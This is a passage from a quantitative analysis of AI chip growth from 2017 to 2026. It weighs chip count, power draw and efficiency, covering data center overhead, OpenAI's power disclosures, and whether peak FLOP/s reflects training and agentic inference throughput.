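| All five, with Amazon | 1.20× | 1.66× | 1.44× | 2.86× | 1.99× |

On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for 17% of the growth in capacity across all five makers, higher power per chip for 48% and better efficiency for 35%. So 58% of the gain in performance per chip came with higher power draw.

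That last figure is a little too high because of a gap in the data. Epoch AI gives no TDP for Amazon's Trainium1, so the 250,000 sold in the 2024 quarter are counted as drawing no power. If each drew between 100 and 300 watts, chip power grew 1.86× to 1.94×, efficiency rose 1.47× to 1.54×, and higher power accounts for 51% to 56% of the gain per chip. Leaving Trainium1 out puts that share at 49%. Epoch AI later reduced its Trainium2 count, which has a smaller effect. Applying that reduction equally to every quarter changes growth in chip power to 1.92× and the efficiency gain to 1.46×.

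Nvidia's figures have no such gap, and the share there is 63%. Google instead got most of its improvement from efficiency. Its TPU v6e has 4.7 times the 8-bit speed of the v5e but draws only 1.7 times the power.

The mix of chips affects average efficiency as well as speed. Nvidia's H20, the weaker model made for China, does about a quarter as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as an H100, so Nvidia's average efficiency rose when H20 sales collapsed. Excluding the H20, the efficiency gain falls from 1.49× to 1.31×.

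The average efficiency of all chips in use improves more slowly than that of new chips, because old chips keep running. From the end of 2024 to late October 2025, the total computing capacity of Nvidia chips sold since 2022 grew 2.43× and their total power grew 2.02×, so their efficiency improved only 1.20×.

### TDP and efficiency from the V100 to Rubin

A chart in *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), by the Japanese bank MUFG, shows how steeply the power draw of a single Nvidia chip has risen. The table combines MUFG's power figures with the chips' rated speeds without sparsity. The Blackwell rows are for chips installed in racks.

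| Chip | TDP (watts) | 16-bit | 8-bit | Shortest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 300 | 0.42 | none | 0.42 |
| A100 | 400 | 0.78 | 1.56 | 3.1 |
| H100 | 700 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.8 |
| B200 | 1,200 | 2.08 | 4.17 | 8.3 |
| B300 | 1,400 | 1.79 | 3.57 | 10.7 |
| Rubin | 2,300 | 1.74 | 7.61 | 15.2 |

(Efficiency is in trillions of operations per second per watt.)

Unofficial figures for Rubin's power range from 1,800 to 2,300 watts, and MUFG's is at the top of that range. At 1,800 watts, Rubin's efficiency would be 2.2 at 16 bits, 9.7 at 8 bits and 19.4 at 4 bits.

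At 16 bits, efficiency rose fivefold from the V100 to the B200 and has since stalled. The B300 draws 17% more power than the B200 and is no faster at 16 or 8 bits. Rubin is between 17% less and 7% more efficient than the B200 at 16 bits, depending on its true TDP. The table therefore offers little evidence that Nvidia has reduced the energy needed for a 16-bit operation since late 2024, even though each Rubin does 1.6 times as many such operations per second as a rack-mounted B200.

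### Why an operation takes less energy than it used to

A circuit uses energy mainly when it charges and discharges its transistors and the wires between them. The energy for each switch is proportional to the capacitance (how much charge the circuit holds at a given voltage) and to the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors have less capacitance, and some generations also run at a lower voltage. Dally estimates that manufacturing contributed a factor of 3 between 2012 and 2024, which is only about 10% a year. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, credits both better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI.

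Specialised designs save energy largely by moving less data. Sending a number across a chip means charging a wire, and a longer wire takes more energy. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices involves 32 numbers and 64 multiplications. Fetching two numbers separately for each multiplication would take 128 fetches, but the V100's tensor core fetches each number once and uses it four times. It also performs the whole calculation with one instruction, so less energy goes into handling instructions. Larger matrix operations in later chips increase both savings.

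Shorter number formats also save energy, since they reduce both the work of each multiplication and the data that the chip has to move.

A faster clock generally needs a higher voltage, which lowers a chip's efficiency. The rack version of the B200, for example, is faster than the version on eight-chip boards but 7% less efficient. Buyers may still prefer the faster version, since the chip costs much more than the electricity.

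### How much of the trend comes from shorter formats

Every row below starts from the V100's 16-bit speed.

| Yardstick, V100 to Rubin | Speed | TDP | Efficiency | Efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 16-bit | 32× | 7.7× | 4.2× | 1.16× |
| Fixed 8-bit | 140× | 7.7× | 18× | 1.36× |
| Shortest format | 280× | 7.7× | 37× | 1.47× |

The power figure is the same whichever number format is used to measure a chip's speed, so the choice of format changes only the efficiency factor. Higher power accounts for 59% of the gain in speed per chip at 16 bits, 41% at 8 bits and 36% in the shortest format. If Rubin draws 1,800 watts, the yearly efficiency gains become 1.20×, 1.40× and 1.51×, respectively.

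The usual estimate is that AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly the same rate. Epoch AI's older *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the efficiency of machine learning GPUs doubled every three years, or grew 26% a year.

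At a fixed 16-bit precision, the efficiency of Nvidia's flagship chips fits the slower rate better, rising about 25% a year from the V100 to the H100. The 40% trend makes more sense if it includes the arrival of tensor cores. The P100, which lacked them, had the same 300-watt TDP as the V100 but less than a fifth of its 16-bit speed. From the P100 to Rubin, 16-bit efficiency rose about 36% a year. As with speed, a rate close to 40% describes the past decade reasonably well, but part of that growth was a one-time gain from tensor cores.

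Dally's longer comparison supports the same conclusion. He reported that speed rose 5,000× and efficiency 1,250× over 12 years, which implies that power per chip rose 4×. This agrees with MUFG's figures of 235 watts for the K20X and about 1,000 for a B200 on an eight-chip board. Without the 64× that Dally attributes to number formats and sparsity, efficiency rose about 20×, or 28% a year.

Across all makers, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.44 in the year to the third quarter of 2025. This matches the 40% trend partly by coincidence, because the disappearance of the H20, Google's switch to the v6e and the missing Trainium1 figure all affected the result.

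### From the chip to the building

A data center needs much more power than its AI chips. Epoch AI estimates the overhead in three steps, based mainly on Nvidia's specifications for the GB200:

- A server draws 1.53 times as much as its GPUs, because it also contains ordinary processors, storage and links between chips.
- All the computing equipment together, called the IT load, draws 1.14 times as much as the servers. The difference goes to network switches and machines that manage the cluster.
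- The whole facility draws 1.4 times as much as the IT load, because of cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion.

Engineers call the last ratio power usage effectiveness (PUE). It usually compares yearly averages, but Epoch AI uses the ratio at maximum load, which determines how large a power supply the site needs.

Each 1,200-watt B200 in a rack requires about 1,830 watts for the server as a whole, 2,090 for all IT equipment and 2,930 for the entire facility. The facility total is 2.44 times the chip's power, so the chips themselves use about 41% of the power. The rest of the servers use 22%, other IT equipment uses 9%, and the building uses the rest.

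Epoch AI puts a data center's total power draw at roughly twice the chips' TDP in its sales hub, but uses a rounded multiplier of 2.5 in its estimate of world power. Differences in cooling could account for most of the gap. For sites without specific evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. With a PUE of 1.2, the product of the three ratios is 2.1 instead of 2.44.

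The choice of multiplier for converting chip power to facility power affects the estimated level of power but not its growth. If a fleet's chip power rises from 5 to 10 gigawatts, facility power doubles in either case, from 10 to 20 gigawatts with a multiplier of 2 or from 12.5 to 25 with one of 2.5. The growth estimate is correct only if the true multiplier stays the same.

### The overhead has been shrinking

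The multiplier has been falling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the server power per GPU for the most common configuration of each generation. Dividing that figure by the GPU's TDP shows how much power the rest of the server adds. The last column uses the same 1.14 ratio for other IT equipment.

| Generation | Chip TDP (watts) | Server power per chip (watts) | Ratio | H100e per megawatt of IT power |
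|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 | 813 | 2.03 | 340 |
| H100, H200 | 700 | 1,275 | 1.82 | 690 |
| B200 in a rack | 1,200 | 1,833 | 1.53 | 1,210 |
| B300 in a rack | 1,400 | 1,944 | 1.39 | 1,140 |

With a PUE of 1.4, the full multiplier drops from 3.2 for the A100 to 2.9 for the H100, 2.4 for the B200 and 2.2 for the B300. A constant multiplier of 2.5 is about right for Blackwell but too low for older chips, so it makes power appear to grow faster than it did.

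The error changes the result for Nvidia's flagship chips. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the capacity sold in H100s, H200s, B200s and B300s grew 3.0×. Their total TDP grew 2.28×, but the power of the servers that hold them grew only 1.83×. Capacity per watt therefore grew 1.31× by TDP and 1.63× by server power. Higher power accounts for 68% of the gain per chip when measured by TDP but only 42% when measured by server power, which is the relevant measure for planning a data center.

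Some of this saving may only be power use that has moved out of the IT load. Air-cooled servers contain fans, whose power counts as IT load, while liquid-cooled racks need fewer fans but rely on pumps and heat exchangers, some of them outside the server. Epoch AI's method would not account for this shift if it applied the same PUE to both types of cooling.

Cooling is also becoming more efficient. MUFG attributes 30% to 35% of data-center power to cooling, and it expects facilities designed for Rubin-class chips to use more than 90% of their power for IT equipment. Their PUE, the ratio of total facility power to IT power, would then be below about 1.11. Lowering PUE from 1.4 to 1.11 would cut a facility's power by about a fifth for the same equipment. That saving couldn't be repeated, because PUE can't fall below 1.

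### Power capacity and energy used

Epoch AI estimated that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand of 31. Epoch calculated this by multiplying the chips' total thermal design power, about 12 gigawatts, by 2.5. The estimate leaves out smaller chipmakers, and Epoch extrapolated part of the data for the last quarter.

A second set of Epoch AI's figures gives a similar result. With a PUE of 1.4, 30 gigawatts of facility power is about 21 gigawatts of IT power. The world's 20 million H100e therefore average about 930 per megawatt of IT power, between the values for Hopper and Blackwell. But if cloud companies' more efficient buildings brought the overall multiplier down to 2.1, total facility power would be 25 gigawatts.

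Actual consumption is lower than either total, partly because some of the chips had not been installed by the end of the year. Assuming a delay of one quarter, 16 million of the 20 million H100e were in operation, which would need at least 24 gigawatts by the same method. The uninstalled chips were mostly Blackwells, so they made up a smaller share of power than of capacity. TDP is also a maximum, and chips draw less when idle or waiting for data.

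Gigawatts measure the rate of energy use, so calculating total energy also requires a length of time. Data centers with 30 gigawatts of capacity would use 263 terawatt-hours in a year if they ran at full power throughout. If they drew 70% of capacity on average, an illustrative figure, they would use 184 terawatt-hours.

In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) puts AI's worldwide power at "tens of gigawatts" in mid-2026 and its share of annual US electricity consumption at a few percent. He compares the worldwide figure with New York State's peak demand. That comparison is fair for capacity but of little use for energy, because New York's average demand is lower than its peak.

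No source has published an estimate for late 2026 as detailed as Epoch AI's earlier figure of 30 gigawatts, but that figure can be roughly extrapolated. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts annual growth in 8-bit computing capacity at 2.6×. If capacity grows that much during 2026 and the stock of chips becomes 1.3 to 1.5 times as energy-efficient, total power will rise from 30 gigawatts to between 52 and 60 gigawatts by the end of the year.

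### Leading clusters and the largest sites

The same gap appears in individual systems over a longer period. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to early 2025, the 16-bit performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5× a year, while their power needs grew 2.0× a year (90% interval: 1.6× to 2.2×). The number of chips grew 1.6× a year, so power per chip grew about 1.25×. On a logarithmic scale, half of the growth in performance came from more chips, about a quarter from more power per chip, and about a quarter from better efficiency.

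They also measured efficiency directly, including cooling, and found that it grew 1.34× a year. This is slightly more than the 1.25× implied by the other two trends, because they fitted each trend separately. Efficiency jumped with each new generation of chips, and more efficient buildings contributed less than 5% a year. However, their method assumes a fixed ratio between the power used by chips and the power used by other IT equipment, so where they had to estimate a system's power, they would miss the shrinking overhead of newer servers.

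The Summit supercomputer needed 13 megawatts in 2019, and the Colossus supercomputer needed an estimated 300 megawatts in March 2025. Power per chip rose 3.2×, from about 470 to 1,500 watts, while speed per chip rose 7.9×. On a logarithmic scale, higher power therefore accounts for more than half of the improvement per chip between these two systems.

Growth has been faster at the largest single sites since mid-2024. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months, from 237 megawatts at Google's Papillion site in August 2024 to about 950 at Colossus 2. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Power has therefore grown 2.3× a year and computing capacity 3.3×, which would put the gain in computing capacity per watt at 1.4× a year.

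That gain depends on which sites held the record. Papillion had about 340 H100e per megawatt, half as many as a site full of H100s, so the trend started low. Epoch AI also infers most sites' capacity from their power, so the two records are not independent measurements.

A site with less power can have more computing capacity if its chips provide more computing per megawatt. In November 2026 Epoch AI ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site first by power, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power against 946 for Colossus 2. New Carlisle uses Trainium2 chips, which Epoch AI rates at about 750 H100e per megawatt. At that rate it has around 780,000 H100e, compared with about 1.1 million at Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so the ranking by power is uncertain.

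### OpenAI's power and compute

Unlike most AI developers, OpenAI has disclosed its total power. Epoch AI thinks the figures most likely refer to IT power and converts them to H100e using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. The 2023 capacity is a rounder estimate from Epoch AI's earlier analysis of frontier labs.

| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | Capacity (H100e) | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
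| 2023 | 0.2 | about 100,000 | 500 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 384,000 | 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,740,000 | 920 |

OpenAI's data-center power roughly tripled each year, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold. Over the two years, power grew 9.5× and capacity about 17×, so power accounts for nearly 80% of the growth in capacity on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's power grew faster than that of leading clusters because the company was renting more sites as well as larger ones.

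The table is good evidence for OpenAI's power but weaker evidence for its efficiency. Epoch AI calculated capacity from power, so the rise in H100e per megawatt comes from Nvidia's specifications and an assumption about how soon OpenAI received new chips. The early disclosures are also heavily rounded, so power could have grown anywhere from 2.2× (0.25 to 0.55 gigawatts) to 4.3× (0.15 to 0.65 gigawatts) in 2024.

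Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's capacity from the company's cloud spending, without using the power figures. That method gives 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million a year later, a 3.2× increase. Power grew by the same factor, which would mean efficiency did not improve. This is hard to believe for a year in which Blackwell replaced Hopper, and the estimate for 2024 could be anywhere from 297,000 to 773,000. Even so, the lower growth figure makes OpenAI's fourfold growth in compute much less certain than the tripling of its power.

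### Why total power still rises

For total power to stay flat, efficiency would have to improve as fast as capacity grows. Capacity has been growing 2.5× to 3× a year and efficiency about 1.4×, so power roughly doubles each year. Ostrovsky argues that much larger models, which attract more customers, add more to power use than better hardware and software save.

A more mechanical explanation is that the prices of Nvidia's chips have risen nearly in proportion to their power draw. At the typical prices in Epoch AI's sales table, an A100 costs $30 per watt of TDP, an H100 $36, and a B200 or B300 $31, so a buyer who spends twice as much gets about twice as many watts. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, spending on Nvidia's chips grew 1.7× and their power 1.9×. Power therefore grows largely with spending, while computing capacity also grows with the chips' efficiency.

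Electricity costs too little to limit spending on chips. Running a B200 and its share of a data center at full power for a year takes about 25,600 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $2,600, compared with roughly $37,000 for the chip.

If power were short, a company could add computing capacity only by using better chips. With 100 megawatts of IT power, it could run about 69,000 H100s or 48,000 B200s. Switching from H100s to B200s would reduce the number of chips by 30% but raise 8-bit capacity by 76%. The gain from the next switch, from B300s to Rubins, would depend even more on the number format. If each Rubin draws 2,300 watts, that switch would more than double 8-bit capacity at the same total TDP but slightly reduce 16-bit capacity.

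## Whether peak FLOP/s reflects the work chips deliver

A chip runs below its rated speed when its arithmetic circuits have to wait for data from memory, for results from other chips, or for software to start the next calculation. If every generation lost the same fraction of its speed, growth in peak FLOP/s would still match growth in useful work. But the loss depends on the task. The speed of newer chips has improved somewhat less than their ratings when training models, and far more when running AI agents.

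### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a task performs for each byte that moves between the chip and its memory. The roofline model uses it to calculate the highest speed a chip could reach on that task:

highest speed = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is how many bytes a chip can read or write per second. Nvidia lists 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 and 8 for the B200, and FPT AI Factory, a cloud provider, lists 4.8 for the H200 and 8 for the B300. Dividing 8-bit speed by bandwidth gives about 590 operations per byte for the H100 and 625 for a rack-mounted B200. A task that needs fewer operations per byte than that leaves some of the chip's arithmetic circuits idle.

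One layer of a language model might have 8,192 × 8,192 parameters, which take up 67 million bytes if stored in 8 bits each. In a training step, a chip might pass 8,192 tokens through the layer together. Each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the step takes 2 × 8,192³, or 1.1 trillion, operations. The inputs and outputs also take up 67 million bytes each, so the intensity is about 5,500 operations per byte.

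When the model writes an answer for a single user, it produces one token at a time. The chip still has to read all 67 million bytes of parameters, but it performs only two operations with each, so the intensity is 2.

| Task | Time for arithmetic (microseconds) | Time for memory (microseconds) | Highest share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training step, H100 | 556 | 60 | 100% |
| Training step, B200 | 220 | 25 | 100% |
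| One token, H100 | 0.07 | 20 | 0.3% |
| One token, B200 | 0.03 | 8.4 | 0.3% |

The chip can calculate and read memory at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the work takes. Arithmetic speed limits the training step, and memory bandwidth limits token generation.

The B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 at the first task and 2.4 times as fast at the second, because Nvidia raised bandwidth almost as much as 8-bit speed. Peak FLOP/s would therefore be a good guide to progress between these two chips, even on a task that uses 0.3% of it. The much larger gains in the tests below must have other causes.

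### Training gains fall short of the ratings

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the arithmetic a model requires. In 2021 Nvidia reported 52% on 3,072 A100s training a model with a trillion parameters, or about 163 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1, which it trained on up to 16,384 H100s. When Meta used all 16,384, each chip delivered about 400 trillion FLOP/s. That is 2.5 times the A100 figure, although the H100's peak speed is 3.2 times the A100's. The comparison is rough because the models differed and a larger cluster spends more time exchanging results between chips.

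DeepSeek-V3 shows how much harder it is to reach a chip's rated speed in a shorter number format. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so training 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported using 2.66 million chip-hours for this on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. Each chip therefore delivered about 340 trillion FLOP/s, or 17% of its 8-bit rating. Meta got more FLOP/s from each chip using 16-bit numbers than DeepSeek did using mostly 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek was at a disadvantage, however, because the H800's links to other chips are slower than the H100's and a mixture-of-experts model needs more communication between chips.

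MLPerf, a set of standard tests run by the industry group MLCommons, gives a cleaner comparison because every participant trains the same model to the same quality. In its 2025 results for a 405-billion-parameter model, Nvidia compares equal numbers of chips.

| Step | Measured gain in training | Rated gain |
|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 (separate training runs) | 2.5× | 3.2× (16-bit) |
| H100 to GB200 (MLPerf) | 2.2× | 2.5× (8-bit) |
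| H100 to GB300 (MLPerf) | more than 4× | 7.6× (4-bit against 8-bit) |

The GB300 falls furthest below its rating, as expected for a run that must keep some layers in higher-precision formats. At a fixed precision, the shortfall is small enough that peak FLOP/s remains a fair measure of progress in training, though it slightly overstates that progress.

### Why memory size and links matter for agents

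An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running a program and correcting its own code. It carries a growing conversation history from one step to the next (Nvidia, 2026). The chip stores intermediate results from this history in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to process the history again for every new token. SemiAnalysis reports that long conversations strain the capacity of a chip's fast memory. Operators then have to move caches to slower memory or to other chips, so performance depends on the whole system.

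A made-up example shows why extra memory can help more than in proportion to its size. Suppose a model's parameters take up 500 gigabytes and each agent's cache takes up 10. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, which leaves room for 14 agents. To produce one token for each agent, the server reads all 640 gigabytes. At the chips' combined memory bandwidth of 26.8 terabytes per second, that takes 24 milliseconds, so each agent gets about 42 tokens per second.

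A server with eight B300s can read about 1,530 gigabytes in the same 24 milliseconds. The parameters still account for 500 of them, which leaves enough for 102 agents at the same speed. The B300 server therefore supports 7.3 times as many agents as the H100 server, although its bandwidth is only 2.4 times as high. This is because reading the same parameters takes up 78% of the H100 server's time but only 33% of the B300 server's.

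Faster links let more chips share one copy of a model's parameters, which leaves more memory for agents. Nvidia connects eight chips at full speed in an ordinary server and 72 in an NVL72 rack. Nine eight-chip servers need nine copies of the parameters, while a rack can share one. In the example, 72 B300s could support about 1,320 agents in a rack, 1.4 times the 918 they could support in nine servers. This comparison ignores the time spent moving data between chips, which also depends on the speed of the links.

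### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. According to *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), the index models how much of a fixed agentic workload each chip can serve and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents.

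Two of its comparisons indicate how much memory and links between chips matter. A GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, but only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed. A B300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, though the silicon is the same. If the index also places its H100s in groups of eight, the larger group accounts for a factor of about 1.9 in the 25-fold gain, and the chip itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 13.

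The choice of index greatly changes the apparent size of the stock. The 1.5 million GB300s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 equal 3.8 million H100s by 8-bit speed, but about 37 million for agentic inference.

Li combined the index with Epoch AI's sales data and found that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. The number of chips is the same under both measures, so the whole difference falls on the performance side of the split. For an example, take growth of 1.75× in the number of chips, which is how fast Nvidia's stock grew in 2025:

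| Measure | Chips | Performance per chip | Capacity | Share from number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit FLOP/s | 1.75× | 1.5× | 2.6× | 59% |
| Agentic inference | 1.75× | 2.6× | 4.6× | 37% |

The share of growth that comes from having more chips is 0.63 times as large for inference capacity as for 8-bit capacity, because ln 2.6 ÷ ln 4.6 = 0.63. This ratio would be the same if the number of chips had grown by something other than 1.75× that year.

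Nexithon Technologies credits the faster growth partly to better software for running models. This is a doubtful reading of the index, because comparing hardware on a fixed workload should exclude software progress. Actual output could have grown faster or slower than 4.6×.

### Measured gains in inference

The index is a model, but tests on real systems also find gains far above the ratings. In one test, AA-AgentPerf, Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding-agent sessions to find how many agents a system can support while still answering each one fast enough.

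| Source | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | GB200 against H100 | up to 55× |
| SemiAnalysis | GB300 against H100, both in 8 bits | up to 65× |
| SemiAnalysis | GB300 in 4 bits against H100 in 8 bits | up to 100× |
| Mujtaba | GB300 against H200, agents per chip | 41× |
| Nvidia | GB300 against H200, throughput per megawatt | up to 15× or 80×, depending on the model |

For the results it published in February 2026, SemiAnalysis used an H100 system that already had the main software optimisations. In *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, Mujtaba reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200 in AA-AgentPerf, a ratio of about 41. The 20× in the title would fit a comparison per unit of power, because a GB300 draws twice as much as an H200. Nvidia puts Rubin at up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt, but it sells both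 chips and chose which comparison to publish.

These "up to" figures are maximums and may overstate the typical gain. When a test sets a minimum speed for each user, an older chip can barely meet it, and the ratio between two chips grows without limit as the older one's output approaches zero. An H200 that supports 1.4 agents is close to that point. The 25× in Epoch AI's index is well below SemiAnalysis's maximum figures and is more plausible as a typical gain.

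Even on a single system, inference speed depends on how many requests it serves at once. In MLPerf Endpoints, a newer MLCommons test, a Rubin system serving 1,536 requests at once produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 for each user. A system of the same class serving five requests produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. According to Nexithon Technologies, one user in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token at the heavier load. At the lighter load, nine in ten waited less than 0.2 seconds. Total output was 61 times higher at the heavier load, so a buyer who wants quick answers gets a small fraction of the advertised throughput.

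Some measured gains are smaller than the hardware suggests. In guidance from Amazon's cloud business, the H200's throughput is only about 9% above the H100's. The two chips have the same FLOP/s, but the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth, so most of the extra bandwidth went unused in that workload. Software holds back other makers' chips. AMD's MI300X is rated at about 1.3 H100e, but SemiAnalysis found that AMD's performance was no longer competitive with Nvidia's with all three of the optimisations that laboratories use together turned on.

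Delays also limit how fast a chip can answer one user. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* notes that memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation, but latency, the wait before the first byte arrives, has not improved. GPU software also splits each token's calculation into many small programs, which take time to start and synchronise. These delays are barely noticeable at ordinary speeds but dominate when a system tries to produce a token in under a millisecond.

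### Growth in total memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is a simpler alternative to an index. In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 had a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, and that this total was growing 4.1× a year. Epoch proposed the total as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models, because memory bandwidth often limits inference.

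Epoch AI estimated total bandwidth by multiplying its sales estimate for each chip model by that model's bandwidth, then adding the results. The sales data combine the H100 and H200, so Epoch AI had to estimate each chip's share. It fitted an S-shaped curve to six pieces of evidence, including reports that H200s made up about 5% of Hopper shipments in the second quarter of 2024 and 55% in the fourth. Its 90% intervals are 68 to 75 million terabytes per second for the total and 4.0× to 4.5× for yearly growth.

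Epoch AI does not divide this growth between more chips and more bandwidth per chip. For Nvidia, a rough division can start from the quarterly chip counts in Epoch AI's January sales table and the H200 shares given above.

| Date | Nvidia chips sold since 2022 (millions) | Total bandwidth (million terabytes per second) | Average per chip (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0.77 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
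| End of 2023 | 2.06 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| End of 2024 | 5.90 | 20.9 | 3.5 |
| October 26, 2025 | 9.47 | about 45 | 4.8 |

From the end of 2022 to October 2025, the number of chips grew 12.3× and average bandwidth per chip grew 2.3×, so the number of chips accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in total bandwidth. The average chip's 8-bit speed grew 3.4× over the same period, so the number of chips accounts for two-thirds of the growth in total 8-bit capacity. In Nvidia's quarterly sales between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025, the number of chips also accounts for more of the growth in bandwidth (54%) than in 8-bit capacity (44%).

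Bandwidth has grown more slowly than FLOP/s. Its growth of 4.1× a year looks much faster than the 2.5× a year for sales of 8-bit capacity only because the bandwidth total leaves out everything sold before 2022 and so started near zero. Measured from March 2022, Nvidia's bandwidth in this calculation also grew 4.1× a year, while its 8-bit capacity grew 4.7×. Bandwidth grew 3.3× a year from the end of 2022, and only about 2.6× during 2025.

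Some chips rank very differently by bandwidth than by FLOP/s. The H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, has 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, more than an H100. H20s made up 3% of the 8-bit capacity Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024, but 18% of the bandwidth. A total in H100e therefore understates how well Chinese companies can run models on H20s.

### The case for and against peak FLOP/s

Makers publish peak FLOP/s for practically every chip, and the figure doesn't depend on the model or software a customer runs. Measured output, however, can change on the same chips. WEKA, a storage company, and the cloud provider Nebius tested an eight-chip B300 server on recorded coding sessions. Nexithon Technologies reports that adding shared storage for the agents' caches raised output per chip-hour 3.7×, largely because the server no longer had to recompute earlier parts of each session. WEKA has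 an interest in that result, but the measurement problem is real. If capacity means tokens produced, it can grow severalfold in a year without any new chips, and dividing growth between chip quantity and chip performance would wrongly attribute that gain to faster chips.

An index also depends on its workload. *Heterogeneous Computing (2026)* points out that agent tasks vary substantially in how much arithmetic they need relative to memory bandwidth and capacity. Nvidia's own figures of 15× for one model and 80× for another show how much the workload can change a comparison. A series based on 2026 agents would probably rate a V100 at almost nothing, although companies bought V100s for quite different work.

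The objection to peak FLOP/s is that it misses much of what recent chips were built to do. Bogaart and colleagues note that performance on inference, a growing use of chips, can improve much more than raw speed suggests. Nvidia cites data from OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, in which the average prompt grew roughly fourfold and an agentic request used 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat.

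Peak FLOP/s is still the better measure for dividing growth since 2017 between more chips and faster chips, because it covers the whole period and tracks training fairly well. It is a poor basis for estimating how many agents the world's chips can run. The evidence since Blackwell suggests that it greatly understates the contribution of better hardware to that number, but one year of index data from one organisation isn't enough to show by how much.
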